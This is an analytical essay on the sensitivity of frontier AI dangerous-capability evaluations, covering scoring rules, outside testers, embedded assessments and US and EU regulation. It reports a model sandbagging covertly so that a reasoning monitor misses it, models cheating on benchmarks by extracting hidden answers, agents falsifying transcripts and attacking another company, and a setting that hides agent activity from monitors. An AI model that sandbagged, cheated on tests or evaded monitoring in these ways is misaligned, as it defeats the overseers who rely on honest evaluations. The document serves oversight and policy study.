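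| Outside testers | Results from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the security company Irregular and Britain's AISI | Whether another team found much the same |

None of these details gives the sensitivity, and measuring it would require a set of models known to be at the Critical level in biology, which nobody has. OpenAI admits that thresholds for its three new Critical biology tests are difficult to set, and says it consulted 14 outside experts.

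Astra scored below the threshold on all four Critical tests. On the test of predicting how small changes to a human protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI argues that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably lacks the more dangerous skill. This argument works only if every dangerous model would score at least 0.60.

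OpenAI publishes one direct estimate of sensitivity, for a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning to detect deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then told Astra to avoid detection as well, and the monitor caught the deception on fewer than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment doesn't show that Astra would do this without instructions.

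### How much the scoring matters

OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its scores imply that Astra answered 38 correctly and refused, or only partly answered, another 16. This gives a score of 63% if those 16 count as failures, 86% if they are excluded and 90% if they count as successes. The threshold for concern, based on experts' answers, is 80%, so Astra exceeds it unless those 16 count as failures.

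OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which gives it alarms on three of its four High biology tests instead of two. In the basic model, a developer that cared only about release would count refusals as failures to avoid false alarms. But another alarm at the High level does OpenAI little harm, since it already has safeguards for that level.

The number of attempts also matters. For an attacker who can keep trying, the number of tasks a model solves at least once is more relevant than its average success rate. On ten long hacking tasks from Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of its attempts on average but solved six of the tasks at least once. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts and solved nine tasks.

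A much larger discrepancy appeared in June, when METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software.

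| How METR treats attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

All three estimates come from the same test, yet the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. If a regulator required extra safeguards for models above 40 hours, this model would be exempt under METR's usual rule but not under either alternative.

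Which rule is better depends on the purpose of the test. An employer wants to know whether a model can do the job as instructed, so cheating should count as failure. Someone worried about hacking might count it as success, because getting hidden answers out of a computer system is a worrying skill. But a model that cheats may be unable to do the intended task, so counting cheating as success can greatly overstate its programming skill.

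METR had its usual rule before it saw these results, and it published all three estimates but called none of them robust. Part of the difficulty was a shortage of hard tasks. When METR (2026) updated its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative tasks. For comparison, in November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

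METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, so this outside judgment depended partly on the developer's own results.

### Alarms that developers raised about their own models

OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had only preliminary results, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

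OpenAI then looked harder, because it worried that Astra had learned in training about the flaws in a public test on which it scored 100%. That test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it remembered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test with 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

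OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system without hints. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. A test that stopped after a day would have found no working attack on the browser.

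OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical on 1 September is hard to reconcile with the idea that it looks only as hard as it must. OpenAI checked whether its first alarm was false, as a company hoping to clear its model would, but it used a new test that could confirm the danger. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

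The case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if an alarm meant no release at all, because it began to release Astra, with extra safeguards, two days after the classification. As the earlier examples showed, a developer that can sell a model with safeguards has less reason to avoid alarms, and one that sells to security companies may benefit from them. OpenAI's agents had also recently compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test, which may have made OpenAI more aware of the harm a missed danger could cause.

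Anthropic made a similarly cautious choice in 2025. After the tests reported in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require the company's stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them.

### Clean results that rest on judgment

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that the model did not reach CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

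A company that wanted only to reassure the public would probably have left out both remarks. A reader can learn from them that the result was close, but not how likely the tests were to detect a model that had crossed the threshold.

The system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July, again reports CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic judged this model largely by comparing it with models it had already assessed. Such comparisons are sensible and take little work, but any mistake in the earlier assessments carries over. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Mythos 5 had really crossed the CB-2 line. Even a perfectly precise comparison showing that Opus 5 is exactly as capable would leave a 10% chance that it has crossed the line too.

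By September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and again found that the model fell short of CB-2. An outside review by MCNAIR points out that the company relies on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from 28 May. Tests with human experts can be more realistic than automated ones, so relying on them is not in itself a sign of weak testing. But such tests are harder for outsiders to repeat, and readers cannot easily tell how much the result depended on the particular experts.

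The threshold's wording has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to refer to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a change of substance.

The new wording is more specific, which should make the threshold easier to test. It also seems harder to reach, and Anthropic's remark about well-resourced attackers would arguably have been more awkward for the company under the old wording. An outsider could check the company's claim that the change is only a clarification by applying both wordings to the same test results and seeing whether the verdict is the same for every model.

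### Short timetables and limited access

Outside testers usually get days rather than weeks to evaluate a model, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). AISI and Apollo, another outside tester, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, testers can design their own tasks, fix faulty ones and rerun them, which reduces both missed capabilities and false alarms.

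Most outside testers can also only send a model requests and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers would miss less if they could see the model's internal calculations or train it further. Testers who can't use a version that does not refuse requests may mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability.

Developers may limit testers' access for reasons other than hiding danger. Testers could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues accept these reasons but think companies can deal with most of the problems as other industries do, for example with temporary accounts and a dedicated contact person. These concerns can therefore explain some restrictions without showing that the restrictions are necessary.

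AISI had time for only part of the work it wanted to do on whether monitors can follow Astra's reasoning. It did not complete tests of Astra as an agent carrying out tasks over many steps. It also found that summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in up to 80% of cases during long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI reported these limitations in its system card, so readers at least know that the outside assessment was incomplete.

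A developer's staff may have had a model for months even if outside testers had only a short time with it. But staff can be rushed too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the company was right to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but that its process for such decisions "is breaking down".

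Sometimes a developer's policy does not require new tests. Anthropic's policy required them after roughly a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of further training and other improvements. Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, was not different enough from Opus 4 to trigger new tests, but Anthropic ran some automated ones anyway. Exempting small updates saves money, but it relies on the assumption that a small change in training cannot produce a large change in dangerous ability.

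Outside evaluators can also depend on developers for permission to publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

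METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, for which METR accepted no payment. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, and the other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. None covered a Google model, so METR's tests cannot be used to compare Google with OpenAI and Anthropic, although Charnock and colleagues count Google among the companies that use outside evaluations in their risk assessments.

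### Do outside testers find more?

If developers deliberately ran weak tests, independent testers with similar access should tend to find more danger than the developers do. The few available comparisons do not show this.

| What the test measured | Developer's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's answers to virology questions, leaving out refusals | About 60% correct | 58% correct (SecureBio) |
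| Astra's attacks on well-protected software | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | None on fully hardened targets (Irregular) |
| Astra's ability to control its written reasoning | 61%, up from 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol | 93%, up from 48% (AISI) |
| Whether Mythos 5 crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research | No | Consistent with the developer's view (METR) |

The two virology scores are close, even though SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra. The scores for control of written reasoning differ more, but they depend heavily on the length of the reasoning, and OpenAI's figure covers only one range of lengths. Both testers found a large increase over the previous model.

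In the hacking tests, OpenAI, the developer, found a more alarming result than Irregular, the outside tester. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and many helper agents. The targets also differed. An outside tester may have less reason to overlook danger, but its test can still be less sensitive than the developer's if it has fewer resources or knows less about the model.

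Two clean results are also less reassuring if both testers would miss the same things. In the running example, suppose a developer and an outsider each run a test with 60% sensitivity and no false alarms. If their misses are independent, two clean results leave a 6.4% probability of danger, which is low enough for release. If both use the same poor elicitation and miss exactly the same models, the second result adds nothing and the probability stays at 14.6%. When an outsider uses supporting software that the developer recommends, the two testers' misses probably overlap more. METR, for instance, received a guide from OpenAI for setting up GPT-5.6 Sol.

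### Why might an assessment be weak?

A weak test could be deliberate, or it could result from a tight budget, a rushed schedule, an unsolved scientific problem or tasks that have become too easy. We would expect to see different patterns under each explanation.

| Explanation | Pattern we would expect |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Weak elicitation mainly where an alarm would be expensive, and better elicitation when the same company wants a high score |
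| Cost | Plenty of cheap automated tests and few with experts or laboratories, whatever an alarm would cost |
| Haste | Mistakes that come to light soon after release, and better testing when a release slips |
| Scientific difficulty | Inconclusive results even from outsiders with no stake in the answer |
| Saturated tests | Top scores on old tests, followed by decisions that rest on judgment |

Scientific difficulty clearly plays a part. METR had no financial interest in a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it could not produce a robust estimate. OpenAI had trouble with a biology test in which a model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was correct, but the test was not meant to reveal that. Some early versions of OpenAI's models inferred it from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true". Astra itself scored zero, although picking one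 protein at random would have been right 20% of the time. That score may reflect a misreading of the task as much as a lack of biological skill. OpenAI has now retired the test.

Saturation is just as well documented. OpenAI has retired two hacking tests because its models had become too capable for the tests to be informative, and thinks two of its High biology tests may have the same problem. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model also saturated many tests, so the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgment calls. It also reports that Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on fixed capability thresholds since February 2026.

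A saturated test cannot give a clean result, because even a moderately capable model gets a high score. If a developer follows its tests mechanically, saturation leads to precaution, as with Astra's High classification in biology. Saturation can lead to unjustified reassurance only if the developer sets the high scores aside and relies on its own judgment. That judgment may be sound, but outsiders cannot calculate its sensitivity, and a strategic developer would have the most freedom in making it.

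OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of healthcare questions 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly, which is some evidence of haste. The test did not measure dangerous capabilities, but similar mistakes could affect tests that do. But OpenAI also spent several weeks strengthening Astra's safeguards and gathering more evidence about its hacking ability, so it was willing to delay at least some of the work.

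Cost explains the limits on outsiders better than it explains the developers' own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both went beyond cheap tests, though both could have spent more. Anthropic relies heavily on human experts for CB-2, which is expensive. OpenAI obtained unpublished laboratory data for its new biology tests and let dozens of agents work for more than a day on a single target.

The evidence that developers choose tests strategically is mostly circumstantial. Tests have raised no alarm at CB-2 or at the Critical level in biology, where an alarm would require new safeguards, while alarms at CB-1 and High have become routine. A strategic developer would produce this pattern, but so would honest tests, since models reach the lower levels before the higher ones. Astra's Critical classification in hacking is an exception. OpenAI's choice of which tests to drop does not fit the pattern neatly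 either, because the company retired two Critical biology tests on which Astra had scored far below the threshold.

The most useful evidence would come from the comparison suggested earlier, between danger tests and the tests that help to sell a model. An investigator could rerun a company's danger tests with the prompts, tools and computing power used in its commercial tests. If scores rose sharply only where an alarm would be expensive for the company, strategy would become a more likely explanation for the weaker original tests than cost or haste. Outsiders could also get several months to test a random selection of models, to see whether they find more with extra time. Testers working inside the company could check whether managers set the thresholds before or after seeing the scores.

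Even good data of this kind would have to cover many models. Suppose that developers miss 40% of dangerous models when an alarm would do them a lot of harm and 20% when it would do them little. An investigator would need about 80 dangerous models of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR's list has 15 reports in three and a half years, and nobody knows how many of the models in them were dangerous. A few public cases can show that a test was weak, but not why the developer chose it.

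## Do present AI rules set a minimum standard for tests?

No AI rule in force in December 2026 sets a minimum sensitivity for dangerous-capability tests. The European Union comes closest, because it requires tests that reflect the state of the art. American state laws mostly make developers publish their own safety plans and keep to them, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. The table compares the rules on five points that matter in the models. (SB and AB stand for Senate Bill and Assembly Bill.)

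| Rule | Requires a test? | Sets its quality? | Shows outsiders the quality? | Fixes the approval threshold in advance? | Makes developers report every run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes | In words, without numbers | Mainly the regulator | The developer sets its own | No |
| California SB 53 | Only what the developer's own plan promises | No | In summary | The developer sets its own | No |
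| New York RAISE Act | As in California | No | In summary | The developer sets its own | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | No | In summary, plus a yearly audit of compliance | The developer sets its own | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No, each verifier proposes its own methods | Verifiers summarise their methods once a year | No | No |
| White House accord | Pledge of independent assessment | No | Depends on each company's agreement with its evaluator | No | No |

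None of these rules requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before release. In the models, a developer that is allowed to release without a test prefers a weak test or none, unless it expects to pay for the harm the release causes or its customers reward a strong test.

### Europe's "state of the art"

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable models. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also do adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm.

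Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and its safety chapter is more detailed. Signatories must use elicitation techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", and must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They must also "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The code allows exceptions to this duty, for instance when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

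This is the kind of minimum test standard that the models support. If the two-month test were normal practice, a developer that ran only the two-day test would fall short even if it reported everything honestly. But the standard is only as high as the industry's best practice. If nobody has a test with more than 60% sensitivity, a test with 60% sensitivity complies. A developer that publishes a better method also raises the standard for itself, which gives it a reason to keep the method private.

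Signatories send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets a summary at most. The reports may be enough for the regulator to judge a test, but customers and investors can't reward a strong test if they can't tell it from a weak one.

The code makes signatories decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, but each developer writes its own criteria. In the persuasion models, a strict threshold improves tests only because the regulator commits to it. A developer that wants to release its AI model does not have the regulator's reason to be strict.

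### State laws that enforce the developer's own plan

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, which capability thresholds they use and how they involve third parties. Developers must follow this framework and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same template.

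A law like this provides part of the commitment that Kamenica and Gentzkow assume, because it binds the developer to a test it has announced, but it doesn't affect which test the developer announces. A developer that needed to satisfy a regulator with a 10% threshold would write the 74% test into its framework. These states don't require permission for release, so a developer that cares only about release could promise even less.

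The promises in existing frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy, under which evaluations are "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", and OpenAI's, under which the company promises independent evaluation "when available and feasible". An outsider would struggle to prove that either company had broken its promise.

A duty to summarise results also allows developers to rerun a test and report only a run that found no problems. The reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues includes the number of runs, but none of the three state laws requires developers to count them.

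### Audits of compliance

Illinois goes further than the other two states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to independent verification. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which largely means whether it follows its own framework (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

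Suppose one developer promises the two-day test and runs it, while another promises the two-month test but stops after six weeks. The auditor would fault only the second, although its test was probably more sensitive. Developers that expect such an audit therefore have a reason to promise less sensitive tests.

The audit is still useful, even though the developer decides what counts as a shortfall. The Illinois law gives auditors access to the developer's records and provides for publication of the results, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An auditor could discover that a company had run a much weaker test than it announced, and the earlier inspection calculation shows why a developer needs to fear that discovery.

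The final text of California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Organizations that apply for designation propose their own benchmarks and methods. Developers don't have to hire one, and the organizations may not accept payment that depends on the result.

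One earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers of certified models a presumption in court that they had taken reasonable care. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later draft would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced standards for assessments. Legislators removed both provisions. Under the law as passed, a court may treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant to a claim for harm, but not as conclusive.

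Without strict standards for the assessments, dropping the presumption was probably wise, because developers could have chosen the most lenient certifier and gained protection from lawsuits. But removing the minimum standards leaves the problem DeMarzo and colleagues found in their model, where sellers who choose their own certificate set the pass mark too low. The verifiers' annual reports may help buyers tell strict verifiers from lenient ones, if buyers read them.

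From 2029, California's companion law will allow only registered auditors to audit compliance with state AI law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company during the audit, whereas an earlier draft barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year may still hesitate to call its tests weak. An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects these two laws to prepare the ground for compulsory audits.

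### When the rules apply and what a violation costs

| Rule | Date of effect | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | State attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | State attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
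| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | State attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Criteria for verifiers due by January 2028 | The agency can withdraw a verifier's designation |
| California AB 1405 | Registry by January 2029 | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | None |

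The Illinois dates and penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Suppose a developer's framework promises a test that costs $10 million, but the developer can release its model without running the test. A $1 million fine would not deter it from skipping the test, even if the state were certain to find out. Under the EU's rules, a company with a turnover of $20 billion risks a fine of up to $600 million, so a 1.7% chance of the full fine would be enough to deter it. That chance depends on whether the Commission can prove that a test fell short of the state of the art, which is harder than proving that a company never ran one.

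A developer that breaks an American state's rules risks more than a single fine. The state might count several violations, and the company could lose customers after a finding against it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If such lawsuits become expensive enough, developers will want better tests to protect themselves, but this lawsuit came after the incidents had happened.

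### What an evaluator inside the company could see

Before the White House accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had each pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment. The evaluators would use the company's internal systems, interview its staff and read its records, including evaluation transcripts and elicitation logs.

Those logs would fill several of the gaps in the law. An evaluator who had them could check how much computing power the developer used, whether it tried further training and how many runs it left out of its report. The logs would not reveal the test's sensitivity, but they would at least show whether the developer spent two days or two months on a test that came back clean.

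In a trial in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The employee found that changing a single software setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitor, a flaw that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

In the second trial, METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They spent six days on site instead of the planned two. They reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. About 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation was missing from the transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, those agents had used techniques for falsifying the record. So even evaluators working on site cannot assume that the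 logs contain every run.

Whether such access better informs the public depends on its terms. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that decides when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good news. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the developer time to prepare. They therefore recommend a continuous presence for evaluators, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

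They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings while the evaluator still disclosed the purpose and dates of the review. In the models of silence, a developer can hide a bad result because outsiders think there may be no result. Publishing the dates would remove much of that doubt, so readers could treat a review without findings as bad news. Readers could not do this if the developer could keep the whole review secret.

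Charnock and colleagues' proposal has a different focus from the running example. They want embedded evaluators to begin with the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, and to examine monitoring, security controls and whether models pursue aims their developers did not intend. They leave out tests of the finished model before release, because outsiders can usually run those remotely. Remote testers can find out which capabilities they can elicit themselves, but not how hard the developer tried to elicit them.

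### What the companies have done since September

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members and can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may redact information in limited areas such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that METR may publicly explain what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

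These terms are much better than those for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had the legal right to restrict. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors in large banks. Unlike a bank, though, which has to admit its inspectors, Anthropic invited METR by choice.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic can therefore still choose which results to release from outside tests of whether its models help with biological weapons, unless METR uses its wider access to report on the same risk. Anthropic also pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports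 that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names four organisations. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce comes closest to checking test quality. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which cover behaviour such as deception. None of the four has announced a review of OpenAI's tests of whether its models can help with biological weapons or hacking.

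Critics say OpenAI promised more. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that assessors have narrow assignments and cannot read the staff's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company chose credible partners but fell short of its September pledge.

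According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This term of the pilot is worth copying because readers who know what an assessor could not examine are less likely to mistake a narrow clean result for a broad one.

### The case for flexible wording

Lawmakers have good reasons not to write a particular test into law. OpenAI has retired two hacking tests because its models had become too capable for them. If a law had required those tests, developers would still be running them. A fixed computing budget would also go out of date quickly, as AISI's results with larger budgets suggest. A published list of tasks would let developers train their models for those tasks.

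A standard worded as "state of the art" can change without new legislation, and its vagueness can lead developers to choose better tests. In the running example, suppose a regulator blocks any model whose test falls short of the standard, and the developer doesn't know whether the standard is 90% or 95% sensitivity. If tests are free and raise no false alarms, a 90% test leads to release 73% of the time when the regulator accepts it, and a 95% test leads to release 71.5% of the time. The developer does better with the 95% test if there is more than about a 2% chance that the regulator will require it. If the 95% test costs $5 million more, that chance must exceed about 9%.

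Flexible wording works only if the penalty for falling short is large. If the regulator can only fine the developer $1 million, not block the release, the developer chooses the 90% test even when it is certain to be fined, because the additional releases are worth $1.5 million on average. Flexible wording therefore suits the EU, with its large fines, better than the American states with their current penalties.

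A regulator can also combine a flexible law with specific requirements that it updates. SB 813 requires California's agency to review its criteria for verifiers regularly, and a similar duty could apply to tests. The regulator might publish minimum computing budgets and elicitation methods each year and require developers to report every run. If each update applied only to assessments begun after its publication, developers would avoid the problem uniQure had when the FDA asked for a different trial after the company had designed its study.

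## Which assumptions of the models are doubtful for frontier AI?

Five assumptions of the basic model are doubtful for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models: the regulator can refuse a release, everyone knows the test's sensitivity, the danger stays the same, the AI model does nothing to influence its own test, and there is only one developer with one release. The assumption that both sides start from the same prior matters less, because concavification works without it.

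### Nobody outside the company may be able to refuse

In the United States, the federal centre that tests new AI models has no power to block them. It has no permanent leader, receives only $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026)). Its British counterpart, AISI, has about eight times the budget but depends on American goodwill. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, but reversed that request in October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)).

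The developer usually decides for itself whether to deploy a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from training to staff use and again before public release. An internal safety group may review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's own standards.

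The persuasion model could still apply within a developer, since it only needs somebody whose decision depends on the test result. The managers who design the test could be the sender, and the board the receiver. As with a regulator, a board with a stricter threshold would get a more sensitive test, and a board already willing to approve release at the 30% prior would get no test. If the people who design the test also decide on release, they have nobody to persuade and will test as much as their own expected losses justify.

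Staff who might resign and customers who might leave may react more gradually than a regulator. If their support falls in proportion to the probability of danger, they have no more influence on the choice of test than the investors in the earlier example, so the developer chooses the cheapest test.

A court looks at the test only after something has gone wrong. Suppose nobody can block a release, but a court makes the developer pay damages for a dangerous one unless its test had a sensitivity of at least 90%. With such a test, the developer releases the model 73% of the time and earns $73 million on average. Without a test, it earns $100 million minus 30% of the expected damages for a dangerous release, so it prefers the 90% test once those damages exceed $90 million. The court in effect sets a minimum test standard, though developers may not learn the standard until the first case.

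### Nobody may know the test's sensitivity

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, found it hard to infer sensitivity from published evaluations. METR, for example, had reported success rates with standard errors, but these measured how much the results might vary with a different choice of similar tasks, not the probability that the tests would miss a danger.

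The persuasion model can still be used for a single decision when the test's sensitivity is uncertain. Suppose the developer and the regulator agree that the sensitivity is equally likely to be 100% or 48%. The average is 74%, so a clean result leaves the probability of danger at 10%, just as it would if they knew the sensitivity was 74%.

But over many releases, the errors no longer average out. Out of 900 models, the developer will release either no dangerous ones or 140, and nobody will know which until harm occurs. Repeating the test is also less reassuring. If misses are independent between runs, two clean runs of a test with a known 74% sensitivity lower the probability of danger to 2.8%. With the test of uncertain sensitivity, they lower it only to 5.5%, because the test may be a bad one.

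The developer's choice depends on how the regulator treats uncertainty about a test's sensitivity. A cautious regulator might assume the lowest plausible value. It would then accept a clean result from a test known to detect 75% of dangerous models but reject one from a test that detects somewhere between 60% and 100%, even though the second test is probably better. Developers would then prefer old, well-measured tests, or pay to measure new ones. A regulator that accepts the developer's own estimate encourages developers to choose tests that seem more sensitive than they are.

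### A clean result loses value with age

AISI's results with more computing power suggest that a model's measured ability depends on the resources people put into using it. After release, users develop better tools and prompts, so a model that was safe when the developer tested it may become dangerous.

Suppose 1% of the remaining safe models become dangerous each month. With a test of 74% sensitivity, the probability that a released model is dangerous is 10% on the day of release, 10.9% after a month and 20% after a year. A regulator that wants this probability to be at most 10% at the end of a six-month permit must require a sensitivity of 89%. For a one-year permit, even a perfect test is not enough, because 11% of safe models become dangerous within the year. A regulator that looks ahead would therefore require stronger tests and issue shorter permits, but shorter permits don't help if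 the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

Someone defending these models could redefine the unknown fact as whether an AI system will be dangerous within six months. The mathematics would still hold, but no test of present ability can fully reveal that fact. In the example, a perfect test of today's ability would detect only 88% of the AI systems that will be dangerous by then.

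Bova and colleagues offer an early formal treatment of a related problem, in which each new AI system is more dangerous than the last. They place danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and give the tests a detection rate r(u) at each level u. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. If the true level is y*, the probability that this estimate is no higher than y is

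exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y*.

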